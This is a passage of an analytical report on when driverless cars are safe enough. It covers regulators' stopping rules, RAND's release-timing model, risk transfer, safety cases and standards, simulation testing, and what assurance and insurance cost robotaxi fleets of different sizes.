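A stopping rule would be easier to introduce. A regulator could review each new service after it has driven the distance over which human drivers would average 20 injury crashes, about 5.3 million miles on Waymo's streets, and suspend it if it has had 30 or more. A service exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 2% chance of suspension, and one twice as dangerous would have about a 96% chance.

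By the time of the review, the dangerous service would still have caused about 20 more injury crashes than human drivers, though only about 0.06 more deaths at average American rates. A regulator could reduce the harm by adding earlier reviews and requiring stronger evidence for each early suspension. Waymo's whole fleet drives 5.3 million miles in less than ten days, while Tesla's robotaxis had not driven that far without supervision by October 2026.

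A count of injuries would miss rare but alarming failures, so the regulator would also need a rule, like the one the London doctors followed, to suspend or restrict the service after a single event of a kind that human drivers hardly ever cause. Both rules require somebody outside the company to have the data. In a drug trial, an independent committee sees results as they arrive, but most driverless car companies don't even publish their mileage.

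### The cost of waiting

Waiting for more proof of safety also harms people if it keeps a safer car off the road. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to estimate how many by comparing a policy of allowing consumers to use driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, lists the assumptions a user has to supply: how much Americans will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, how fast driverless cars will spread and improve, whether they will increase traffic, and whether older ones can be upgraded. From these assumptions, the model estimates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles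 May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From the start |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over the long run, and in most scenarios over the short run. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

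A simplified version of the calculation shows where the lives come from. In any year,

lives saved ≈ *D* × *s* × *e*

where *D* is the number of deaths there would have been without driverless cars, *s* is their share of all miles, and *e* is how much safer they are. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 5% of miles and are 10% safer save about 185 lives. Cars that drive half of all miles and are 90% safer save 16,650. The slightly safer cars of the early years therefore contribute very little themselves. Their release matters because, in the model, it brings forward the time when excellent cars are common.

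The result therefore depends on whether cars need wide release to improve. Kalra and Groves accept that waiting would cause few or no extra deaths if cars could improve quickly without wide release, but they found this implausible. Waymo's experience makes it seem more plausible. Its cars reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes while driving less than 0.01% of American miles. They needed public roads and have achieved this only within a limited domain, but they didn't need millions of customers using cars barely better than a human driver. A third policy, starting with a small fleet and expanding it as its record improves, probably keeps much of the benefit of learning early while exposing far fewer people.

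Releasing cars that are 10% safer is also difficult in practice because nobody could identify them. By the method Kalra had used with Susan Paddock a year earlier, a fleet with a 10% lower death rate would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show it, which would take nearly 250 years at Waymo's pace. A regulator who aimed for cars that were 10% safer might easily approve one that was 10% less safe. RAND quotes Kalra as saying that a safety threshold isn't enough without a way to tell when a car has reached it.

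This is one reason Philip Koopman wanted a much larger margin. In a published discussion, *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), he put the target at 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly because he expected real roads to be harder than the tests. If a company believes its car is ten times safer than a human driver but has overestimated by a factor of five, the car is still twice as safe.

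In the same discussion, William Widen, a law professor, objected to the bolder argument that companies may release cars that are *less* safe than human drivers in the hope that the cars will improve. Widen called this "losses now, gains later" and said it looked a lot like using people as guinea pigs. His objection doesn't apply to Kalra and Groves, whose argument concerns cars that are safer than the average driver from the first day, but it does apply to any company that can't show the same about its own cars.

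Kalra and Groves also recognised that public anger after a crash could halt the whole industry. Kalra suggested that the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". So far the anger has fallen on individual companies. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept growing. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Readers can check the model themselves by rerunning it with other inputs.

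### Why a lower average may not be enough

Suppose 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians die each year on a city's roads. After driverless cars arrive, the numbers change to 40 and 36. Total deaths have fallen by 24%, but pedestrians are 20% more likely to die than before. Many pedestrians never ride in the cars, so the argument that everyone gains from a safer average fails for them.

Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. They cite a 2020 European Commission report that recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Waymo's record is reassuring about pedestrians and cyclists, but less so about road workers, because the company's cars have repeatedly driven into closed lanes where people were working.

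Taken literally, the Commission's rule would be impossible to follow, because an analyst who divides road users finely enough will always find some group that suffered more harm than usual that year by chance. The rule is workable if regulators name the groups in advance and choose those with a special claim to protection, such as children, wheelchair users and people working in the road.

Companies can also shift risk from one area to another. Widen has argued that testing in poor districts is unfair partly because courts tend to award less compensation to people who live there. Cars driving to pick up passengers may also add traffic to streets whose residents seldom use the service. Neither problem shows up in a city-wide crash rate.

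Sometimes the kind of crash matters as much as the number of crashes. Koopman and Widen imagine that driverless cars halve all road deaths, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would call that a success. One explanation is that such a regular pattern suggests a fault that somebody could fix, so the deaths are no longer an unavoidable part of a safer system.

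Shared software can produce such patterns suddenly. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a large power cut affecting traffic signals could disable hundreds of cars at once. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 caused the stoppages they had warned about, but not the cluster of severe crashes they feared.

A good average safety record can also hide negligence. If a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, the company might argue that its fleet has saved many more people. No court would accept that defence from a human driver. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold the computer to the standard of a competent driver in each case and to make the manufacturer responsible.

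Slotkin answers such complaints by saying that people drive illegally past school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year, while a company can correct a driverless car's mistake across its whole fleet. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he argued that we accept reckless humans but demand perfect machines. He has a point, and it would be perverse to ban a fleet that saves lives because it sometimes breaks a rule. But a company can also fail to correct a mistake, as Waymo did when its cars kept entering freeway construction zones after a recall. In that case, a regulator can forbid what the cars do badly without stopping the rest of the service.

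### Six criteria for "safe enough"

Koopman and Widen propose six criteria, all of which an acceptably safe car should meet. The last column of the table applies them to Waymo, which has the longest record.

| Criterion | What it requires | Waymo in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions and vehicles | Met for injuries on surface streets, unproven for deaths |
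| No risk transfer | No added risk for vulnerable groups | Apparently met for pedestrians and cyclists, doubtful for road workers |
| No negligent driving | Almost no behaviour that would be negligent in a person, and good defensive driving | Lapses with school buses and closed lanes |
| Industry standards | Engineering that follows agreed safety standards | A question for auditors, which crash counts can't settle |
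| No unreasonable risk | Each dangerous behaviour dealt with separately | Recalls, and a freeway ban in California |
| Ethics and equity | Openness, accountability and fair treatment | Publishes crash data, but not how often its cars need remote help |

The words "comparable vehicles" in the first row matter because newer cars have safety features that many older cars lack. Koopman and Widen describe a car with automatic emergency braking whose death rate is 10% below that of the general fleet, which is older. All of the improvement might come from the braking, and the same car might be even safer with a person driving it. They call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of an older safety feature offsets the faults of a new one. In one analysis they cite, early users of a driver-assistance system had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

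The framework has no rule for a car that meets five criteria and fails one. If failing any criterion bars a car from the road, Waymo should probably stop operating, and its passengers would go back to human drivers, who would also fail several of the criteria. It seems better to require every car on the road to meet the first criterion, and to use the others to decide where and how the cars may drive. California did roughly this when it closed its freeways to Waymo but not its streets.

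Developers disagree about how much weight to give the first criterion. Some regard a long record of safe miles as proof, and see public doubt as a failure to understand statistics. Others, often engineers who have worked on aircraft or other dangerous machines, want to know why the software acts as it does before they trust its record. The first group compares machine learning to a vaccine, which doctors can use on good statistical evidence without a full explanation of how it works. The second group replies that somebody has to sign off on the system, and can't responsibly do so if nobody understands the network. The vaccine comparison is fair for injuries, where the evidence is plentiful. Evidence about deaths and new software is thin, so judgments of safety there have to rely more on understanding why the car behaves as it does.

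### What the public will accept

The public seems to want a far bigger improvement than 10%. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, first published in 2018, which found that people might tolerate driverless cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that the cars would need to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Respondents answered before any company offered driverless taxi rides, so familiarity may have softened their demands since.

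Slotkin attributes such demands to a natural fear of what we can't control. Some people feel safe driving after two drinks but are afraid of a robot that is statistically a better driver. This fear is probably part of the explanation, but people also have sensible reasons to ask more of a company than of a neighbour. The company profits from the risk, knows much more about it than they do, and can repeat one mistake in thousands of cars.

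In 2018 and 2019 the British government held workshops on driverless cars with 150 people in five places, each over three weekends. The participants were chosen to reflect the diversity of the population. They heard from experts, so their answers were better informed than most survey responses, though 150 people are too few to give reliable percentages. Many were optimistic, especially about what the cars could do for disabled people. They expected accidents and expected engineers to learn from them, but one did not want those accidents to involve their own family. Their support depended on proof of safety, clear accountability, new regulators, and benefits that reached more than a few people.

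American politicians have heard similar doubts. The doctors' letter criticised efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. Residents there remain, in effect, in the control group. Comparing these places with cities that have robotaxis would help show what residents lose when the vehicles are blocked.

### Should people still be allowed to drive?

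If driverless cars become clearly safer, human drivers will be the ones who impose an avoidable risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Sparrow and Howard build this into an argument:

1. People may risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others.
2. Once driverless cars are less dangerous to others than human drivers are, anyone who takes the wheel adds a risk that the trip doesn't require.
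3. We already forbid drunk driving because it adds such a risk.
4. Therefore, the law should forbid human driving too.

The same reasoning makes it wrong to sell driverless cars before they reach that point. Sparrow and Howard expect the shift away from human driving to be gradual. An injured pedestrian might sue a driver for switching off a safer automatic system, and insurers might charge more for cars with a steering wheel. Sparrow and Howard think governments are more likely to ban manual controls in new cars than to outlaw driving all at once, because people keep cars for about a decade.

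According to the figures given earlier, human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars have about 0.67. Doubling Waymo's rate to allow for the miles its cars drive empty leaves a difference of about 2.4 crashes per million miles. Someone who drives ten miles across San Francisco instead of taking a robotaxi therefore adds roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of an injury crash. That is small, but most drunk trips also end safely, and we forbid drunk driving because of the harm it causes over millions of trips.

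However, a sober and careful driver adds less risk than this. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a few reckless drivers cause most deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most. They think governments should still go by total deaths, as they do in public health, and that engineers would soon make the cars safer than most drivers too.

Lundgren's good reply is that driverless vehicles should be compared with human driving made safer by technology, rather than with human driving today. About a third of the human errors behind American crashes involve intoxication, 30% involve speeding and 20% involve distraction. Alcohol locks, speed controls and attention monitors could prevent many of these errors, and a person assisted by this technology might be safer than either an unassisted driver or a driverless vehicle. Similarly, medical researchers normally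 test a new drug against an effective treatment, if one exists, instead of a placebo. If governments can remove most of the danger while leaving people at the wheel, the second step of Sparrow and Howard's argument no longer justifies a ban.

Sparrow and Howard would answer that the public has never demanded speed limiters because they take something away from drivers, whereas a driverless car gives its owner free time. Lundgren concedes that no country required alcohol locks in all new cars in 2020, and that driverless cars may prove safer than the way people actually drive. But the argument applies only to people who have a driverless car available for the trip. In late 2026 that includes many residents of San Francisco and Phoenix, but hardly anyone in the countryside.

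## Can safety be assured at a price a driverless service can pay?

A company replaces its fleet's software long before the cars have driven far enough to show that any one release rarely kills people. It therefore needs other evidence of safety, much of which it must produce again whenever the car or its surroundings change. No company publishes what this costs. On reasonable assumptions, a service with thousands of busy cars could pay for it out of fares, but one with a hundred cars would have to rely on investors' money.

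### What a safety case contains

Engineers usually set out their evidence in a safety case, which *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) divides into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes work after any single fault". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, including test results, design documents and past experience. An argument explains why the evidence is good enough for the claim. Nuclear, defence and medical engineers already use safety cases.

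The following fragment, with invented details, concerns the freeway roadworks that Waymo's cars kept entering in 2026. "The car is safe around roadworks" is too vague to test, so the first step is to replace it with a precise claim, "On Phoenix freeways, a car running the current software enters a closed lane less than once in ten million miles and does not endanger a worker when it does." The next step is to divide this claim into smaller ones that tests can support.

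| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closed lane from 200 metres away | Detection tests on recordings of 2,000 work zones | Crews elsewhere may set out cones differently |
| Having recognised the closure, it stays out | Simulated approaches in heavy traffic | The planner may give another hazard priority |
| If it enters anyway, it slows down and leaves without endangering a worker | Track tests with moving dummies | Real workers are less predictable |

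The argument also needs what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim, here that the three sub-claims cover every way the car could harm a worker. If the car could knock a barrier into a worker while driving in the next lane, the safety case would be incomplete even if the car passed every test.

The first two rows cover the causes that Waymo suggested for its cars' behaviour in May. Driving data alone could support the figure of one entry in ten million miles only after about 30 million freeway miles without an entry, so most of the evidence has to come from the tests.

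The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, and people who set out to show that their car is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Recording doubts alongside the evidence helps, but an outside reviewer who looks for omissions probably helps more.

### What the main standards cover

Three standards deal with different parts of this work.

ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults, grades hazards from A to D. For grade D, the most serious, its target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers know how to meet such targets because they can measure how often a chip or a motor fails.

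ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers fix the known hazards and search for unknown ones, for example through road testing. They search until they can argue that few remain, but it is difficult to know when they have reached that point.

**UL 4600**, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle with no human driver. It lists the subjects the case must address, including maintenance, remote staff and other road users. It requires an independent assessment and requires the company to keep checking after launch whether the case still holds. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or say how to build the car.

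A company could follow all three standards and still have an unsafe car if its evidence was poor. The standards mostly make it harder to forget something. The evidence is weakest for the part of the car that recognises its surroundings.

### Why learned perception is hard to verify

Ordinary verification compares software with a specification. A specification for braking might require full pressure within 200 milliseconds of a command, and engineers can test or even prove that the code achieves this. Nobody can write an equally exact description of every image that contains a pedestrian, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. The training data define what the network should do only for the examples they include.

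Researchers have tried to verify a narrower property called pointwise robustness. Let *f*(*x*) be the label that the network gives to an image *x*. The network is robust at *x* if

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *y* in a small neighbourhood of *x*

A network is robust around an image if slightly changing the image doesn't change the label. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that this offered little assurance because the choice of neighbourhood around each image is arbitrary, the usual measures of distance between images don't match what people see as similar, and nobody can list all the images that the car will meet. An attacker can also just cover a stop sign. And a network can be perfectly robust around an image while missing a pedestrian in it and in every similar one.

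Methods for proving properties of software have improved since that 2019 assessment, and cheaper proofs are valuable for the ordinary code around the network. When Bloomfield and colleagues checked YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and places where the program could load wrong but plausible settings into the network. A tool can find such errors without a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. But to prove that the network perceives correctly, engineers must first specify what correct perception is, and better proof tools do not provide that specification.

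*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends designing the car so that less depends on any single network. A simpler safety monitor can overrule the complex system's dangerous decisions, and sensors of different kinds can check each other. This makes the safety case easier because a rule about following distance has a specification. But the design also adds parts and new ways for them to interact, and the monitor can't protect a pedestrian no sensor detected.

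### What simulation saves

Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones, and nobody gets hurt. However, if a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully, crashes will be as rare as they are on real roads, so the tester still needs an enormous number of miles to observe a few.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but to make a dangerous move when doing so would test the car. To make training more efficient, they removed the uneventful moments from the data and kept only the critical ones. They then ran a real automated car on test tracks, with its software responding to the simulated traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. If it worked equally well for deaths, it would cut a 275-million-mile test to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

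A car in such a test crashes far more often than it would on the road, so the tester has to weight each crash by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability of the situation in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cut-ins. The tested car then crashes once per million encounters, so a tester would need 100 million encounters to observe 100 crashes. If the simulated drivers cut in dangerously during half of all encounters, 20,000 encounters are enough. Because these cut-ins are 5,000 times as frequent as real ones, each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash, and the estimated rate is still one per million encounters.

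The saving is real, but the estimated crash rate depends on *p*. If drivers cut in five times as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and a longer test won't reveal the error. A longer test also won't reveal the error if simulated rain affects the sensors less than real rain does. Accelerated testing removes the uncertainty that comes from having few crashes, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator.

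Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues therefore want developers to justify their confidence in the simulator as a separate part of the safety case. The natural way to do this is to compare the simulator's predictions with real events that happen often enough to measure, such as hard braking and minor collisions. Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of driving to compare against, while a new company has almost none. Even Waymo would have to extrapolate from minor collisions to fatal ones.

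Simulator tests are also weaker evidence of safety if a company trains its driving software in the same simulator. The Chinese operator Pony.ai improves its software through repeated practice in simulated traffic, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). This is a sensible way to expose software to rare situations, but software trained this way may learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes, such as simulated cyclists who always swerve the same way. It would then score better in a test that shares those mistakes. The evidence would be stronger if a separate team built the test scenarios from real recordings.

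### Why the bill comes back

The safety argument for a driverless car has to change as the car changes, whereas a bridge needs one main argument, with inspections afterwards. In the roadworks example, each kind of change means re-examining a different part of the argument.

| Change | What the company has to check again |
|---|---|
| A new software release | Whether the car still handles the zones that it handled before |
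| A new set of sensors | Whether recordings from the old sensors still count as evidence |
| A new city | Whether local roadworks resemble those in the tests |
| A rare event | Whether the list of sub-claims was complete |

Waymo faces all four at once. Its new vehicle, the Ojai, has 42% fewer sensors than the previous one, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Fewer sensors make each car cheaper, but old recordings show only what the old sensors could detect, so Waymo has to spend some of the saving on new tests. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo also lists 15 more American cities as "up next". Each time its cars entered a closed freeway, Waymo had reason to doubt a safety argument it had presumably thought complete.

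A good safety case limits the repetition because it records which claims depend on which parts. If a release changes only the passenger's screen, the company shouldn't have to repeat the roadworks tests. Companies can also automate much of the remaining testing by running every release through a growing library of past scenarios. Recording dependencies helps less with newer systems that use one large network for most of the driving. Retraining such a network to handle cones better might change how it responds to cyclists, so the company can't safely assume that any claim is unaffected.

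Companies often add to the cost of assurance by starting it late. Adding a second, independent braking system at the design stage costs far less than adding one to a finished car. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues found that developers of autonomous vehicles tended to make the car work first and add assurance and security gradually. This suits a company that has to impress investors, but they warned that it might produce a design that nobody could ever deploy.

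### How much safety does a company have to buy?

A company could always run another test or fit another sensor, so it needs a rule for when to stop. British safety law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it as low as reasonably practicable. In 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapse in an unsupported roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that a precaution is not reasonably practicable if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This rule is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which lets a company refuse any precaution that costs more than it is worth.

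Suppose a software improvement costs £4 million and prevents one death per billion miles, and that society values preventing a death at £2 million. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 70,000 miles a year, covers 1.4 billion miles in five years. The improvement would prevent 1.4 deaths, worth £2.8 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because it costs about 1.4 times its value. The law doesn't fix a ratio for the British test, but the company would probably have to pay, because a cost 1.4 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

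A fleet of 100 cars would cover only 35 million miles in that time. The same improvement would prevent 0.035 deaths, a benefit worth £70,000, and would cost 57 times as much, so this company could refuse to make it. Pedestrians would then be in more danger crossing in front of its cars than in front of the larger fleet's cars. British regulators reduce this problem by treating established good practice as a minimum for everyone, but this doesn't help with improvements that aren't yet established practice.

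The test also gives no basis for choosing between designs that are equally safe overall. Menon and Alexander point out in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that several designs may meet it while spreading the risk differently. If engineers make a detector more sensitive, it misses fewer pedestrians, but the vehicle brakes more often for things that aren't there, which endangers people in the car behind.

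They describe two policies for such choices. Suppose cyclists face 8 units of risk and passengers 4, and the company can afford to remove 4 units in total. "Fairness in improvement" means reducing both risks by the same amount, to 6 and 2. "Fairness in outcome" means making them equal, at 4 each, which cyclists would presumably prefer. The total is 8 either way, so we can't use a limit on total risk to decide which policy is better.

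Menon and Alexander want companies to record these decisions in an ethics assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case. The company would have to support five main claims:

1. Its engineers followed a suitable professional code.
2. It has specified how the car should balance risks between people, in a way that fits local law and expectations.
3. The design reflects that balance.
4. Tests show that the car behaves accordingly.
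5. The company finds and corrects any later behaviour that conflicts with it.

For each risk, the company would also record who is exposed, what causes the risk, and where and when the harm would occur. Recording the place and time would capture harms that crash counts miss, such as a traffic jam that delays an ambulance several streets away. They argue that the company should tell the public about its choices, because people can't consent to a risk that nobody has explained to them.

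The method doesn't determine which balance is right, so a company could document a selfish policy perfectly. Menon and Alexander also presented it without applying it to a working vehicle. Using the method would probably cost little compared with road testing. Companies may be deterred more by how awkward it would be to explain a written decision to favour passengers over pedestrians after a pedestrian's death. That is a reason for regulators to require the record.

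### What a robotaxi earns and costs

Waymo's accounts are not public, and Alphabet reports its results within Other Bets, a division that includes other businesses. Hong reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. If all of the latest loss were Waymo's, it would be roughly $315 per trip. The true figure is lower, but nobody outside the company can say by how much, or how much of it comes from safety work.

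Outside estimates give a rough idea of fares. Sacra, a private research firm, puts Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026. Waymo was providing just over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week at the time, which works out at about $17 a ride and $1.70 a mile, including miles driven without a passenger. Sacra's figures for the end of 2025 imply only about $12 a ride, so neither per-ride figure is very reliable.

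The cars also make fewer trips than investors might hope. In February each made about 19 trips a day. By November the fleet had grown to about 4,000, and each car averaged about 18 trips a day. FutureSearch cites a calculation in which a $125,000 robotaxi pays for itself in a year at 30 trips a day. At 18 trips a day it would take 20 months.

Cheaper vehicles would shorten the payback period. FutureSearch puts the Ojai's base vehicle at about $32,000 and concludes that it could pay for itself in three or four months. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the price appears to leave out the sensors and computers that Waymo adds in Arizona. The saving could also disappear, because Zeekr builds the vehicle in China and two American senators have introduced a bill to ban Chinese-linked imports.

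Remote assistance seems affordable at Waymo's staffing level. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 613,000 hours a year. At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs $24.5 million, or 12 cents a mile. If Waymo needed one agent for every five cars instead of every 43, the cost would be about a dollar a mile, most of the revenue. The companies' refusal to tell Senator Markey how often their cars need help therefore matters commercially as well as for safety.

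### Spreading the assurance bill

These figures allow an estimate of how fleet size affects the cost of assurance. The first table gives running costs per mile. Several of these costs are assumed because operators don't publish them.

| Running cost | Per mile | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $0.29 | Assumed: $100,000 with sensors, lasting 350,000 miles |
| Remote assistance | $0.12 | Waymo's staffing, assumed wage |
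| Insurance | $0.10 | Assumed |
| Charging, cleaning, repairs, depots and other staff | $0.45 | Assumed |
| Total | $0.96 | |

Suppose also that assurance costs $100 million a year, whatever the size of the fleet. That would pay for a few hundred engineers, simulation computing, test tracks and outside reviewers. Suppose each car drives 70,000 miles a year, close to Waymo's average in February.

| | 100 cars | 4,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
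|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 7 million | 280 million | 1.4 billion |
| Running cost per mile | $0.96 | $0.96 | $0.96 |
| Assurance cost per mile | $14.29 | $0.36 | $0.07 |
| Total per mile | $15.25 | $1.32 | $1.03 |
| Left from $1.70 of revenue | −$13.55 | $0.38 | $0.67 |

The service breaks even at about 1,900 cars. No plausible fare would let the fleet of 100 break even, whereas at 20,000 cars assurance costs less than insurance. The profit in the middle column, for the fleet of 4,000, depends on the fare. At the lower fare of $12 a ride, revenue falls to about $1.20 a mile, that fleet loses 12 cents a mile, and the service needs about 6,000 cars to break even.

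Assurance may not be the main reason companies with large fleets lose money. A company that also spends $1 billion a year on developing its technology needs about 21,000 cars to break even at the higher fare, which is close to the fleet size Waymo is targeting for the end of 2027. Reducing the share of miles driven without a passenger from half to a third would raise revenue from $1.70 to about $2.27 per mile driven. The extra 57 cents is more than the assurance cost per mile for a fleet of 4,000.

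Treating safety as a single fixed cost also makes expansion look too easy, because some of the work has to be repeated in each city. Suppose each city adds $5 million a year for mapping, local tests and work with its fire department. With 1,200 cars, roughly Waymo's fleet in San Francisco, this comes to 6 cents a mile. With 40, closer to its fleet in Denver, it comes to $1.79 a mile, more than the cars earn. Around 100 cars would earn enough to cover it. A company with thousands of cars spread thinly across many cities may therefore be worse off than one with fewer cars concentrated in a few.

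Chinese companies' accounts fit this picture fairly well. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis of Pony.ai's results, reports that its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now each earn more than they cost, after the company cut the cost of its driving system's parts by 70%. But this surplus doesn't cover head-office research, launches in new cities or expansion abroad. Pony.ai's operating expenses for the quarter were $76.6 million, or about $27,700 for each of its 2,768 robotaxis, though some of that went on trucks. Its operating loss was $68.7 million. 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reports that Pony.ai's rival WeRide also lost money, even though its revenue rose by 88%.

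### Insuring a fleet in a new city

Insurance is a useful check on a safety case, because an insurer loses money if it believes a bad one. Pony.ai says its premium per car fell by 19% on renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. A company may choose which good news to report, but a lower premium at least reflects the insurer's judgement of the risk.

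It is harder to set a premium in a city where the company has never driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies an old actuarial method to Waymo. The insurer averages the city's own crash rate with the rate for all cities, and gives the city's record a weight of

*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

where *w* is the distance driven there, and *K* is larger when chance explains more of the variation and real differences between cities explain less. The paper covers 648 crashes of all kinds, including minor ones, over an estimated 116 million miles.

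| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's rate is far above the others, but the insurer would mostly disregard it because it comes from so few miles. The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record gets half the weight only after the fleet has driven that distance there, which would take 800 cars about a year.

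For a city with no record, the paper bases its forecast on places with similar streets. Boston resembles San Francisco, for example, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The resulting ranges are very wide, from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. An insurer might reasonably charge extra for that much uncertainty.

The middle forecasts of 0.68 for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston should not be used as prices, because they are all well below the rate in any city where Waymo has driven. They seem to be low because the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the paper's model, the version involved in nearly all of the crashes raises the rate about sixfold. The omission may also have made the ranges too wide, because the data determine the combination of the baseline and the version effect more precisely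 than either one separately.

The paper also models crashes rather than claims, which are more than ten times rarer, and doesn't estimate what each claim would cost. Its simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to tell reliably whether matching similar streets improves the forecasts.

Its description of the problem is still persuasive. An insurer can usually assume that next year's drivers will be much like this year's, but a software release can change how every car drives overnight. A company with a long record in many cities can give the insurer past data to draw on. A new company entering its first city can't, so its insurance may cost most when it has the fewest miles over which to spread its other costs.

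### Who can afford to get that far?

Investors have been willing to fund Waymo's growth. It raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The $21 billion would cover about two and a half years of losses, even if all of Other Bets' losses were Waymo's, but Waymo also has to buy cars with it. When it announced the February funding, Waymo (2026) wrote that it was "no longer proving a concept". That is true of the driving, but Waymo has not yet shown that the business can pay for itself.

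General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, before the service became profitable. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying the company in 2016, or over $10 million for each of the 950 cars that Cruise recalled after one of them dragged a pedestrian. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. The crash made both problems worse, because Cruise lost its permits and fares while most of its costs continued. A company therefore needs enough money to survive a long suspension as well as to reach a profitable size.

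Assurance is largely a fixed cost, so it becomes affordable as fleets grow. A large fleet also produces data that make simulators more credible and insurance cheaper. None of the available figures suggest that proving safety is too expensive for a service of Waymo's size.

The other concern is that very few companies will be able to assure safety at a price they can afford. Besides Waymo, the plausible candidates in late 2026 are Tesla, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, and even some of these have few vehicles for the number of cities they serve. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July, spread over more than 60 cities, or about 30 to a city. If only two or three companies survive in a country, fares may stay high, and a regulator may hesitate to suspend a company that much of a city relies on.

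Smaller companies can avoid the full cost of safety assurance. They can choose an easier domain, since a slow shuttle on a private campus needs a much simpler safety case than a taxi on a freeway. They can also buy a driving system from a company that has already paid for most of the assurance. Pony.ai is increasingly such a supplier, and sales of products, mainly robotaxis for its partners' fleets, made up 46.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The buyer still has to show that the system is safe on the streets where it will operate.

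Sharing data and safety cases would also reduce the cost of assurance. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues call for companies to pool data on incidents, training and reliability, and they offer generic safety cases that others can adapt. With a public library of roadworks recordings, new companies would not each have to collect their own, and Waymo might have learned about arrangements of cones that its cars had not encountered. Large companies have little commercial reason to contribute, because the cost of assurance protects them from competitors.

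Without such help, a small company can most easily save money by doing less safety assurance, since passengers can't tell the difference until something goes wrong. A regulator can prevent this by requiring an independently reviewed safety case before any car carries passengers. That would probably reduce the number of competitors further, but the public should not want a company on the road if it can compete only by skipping tests.

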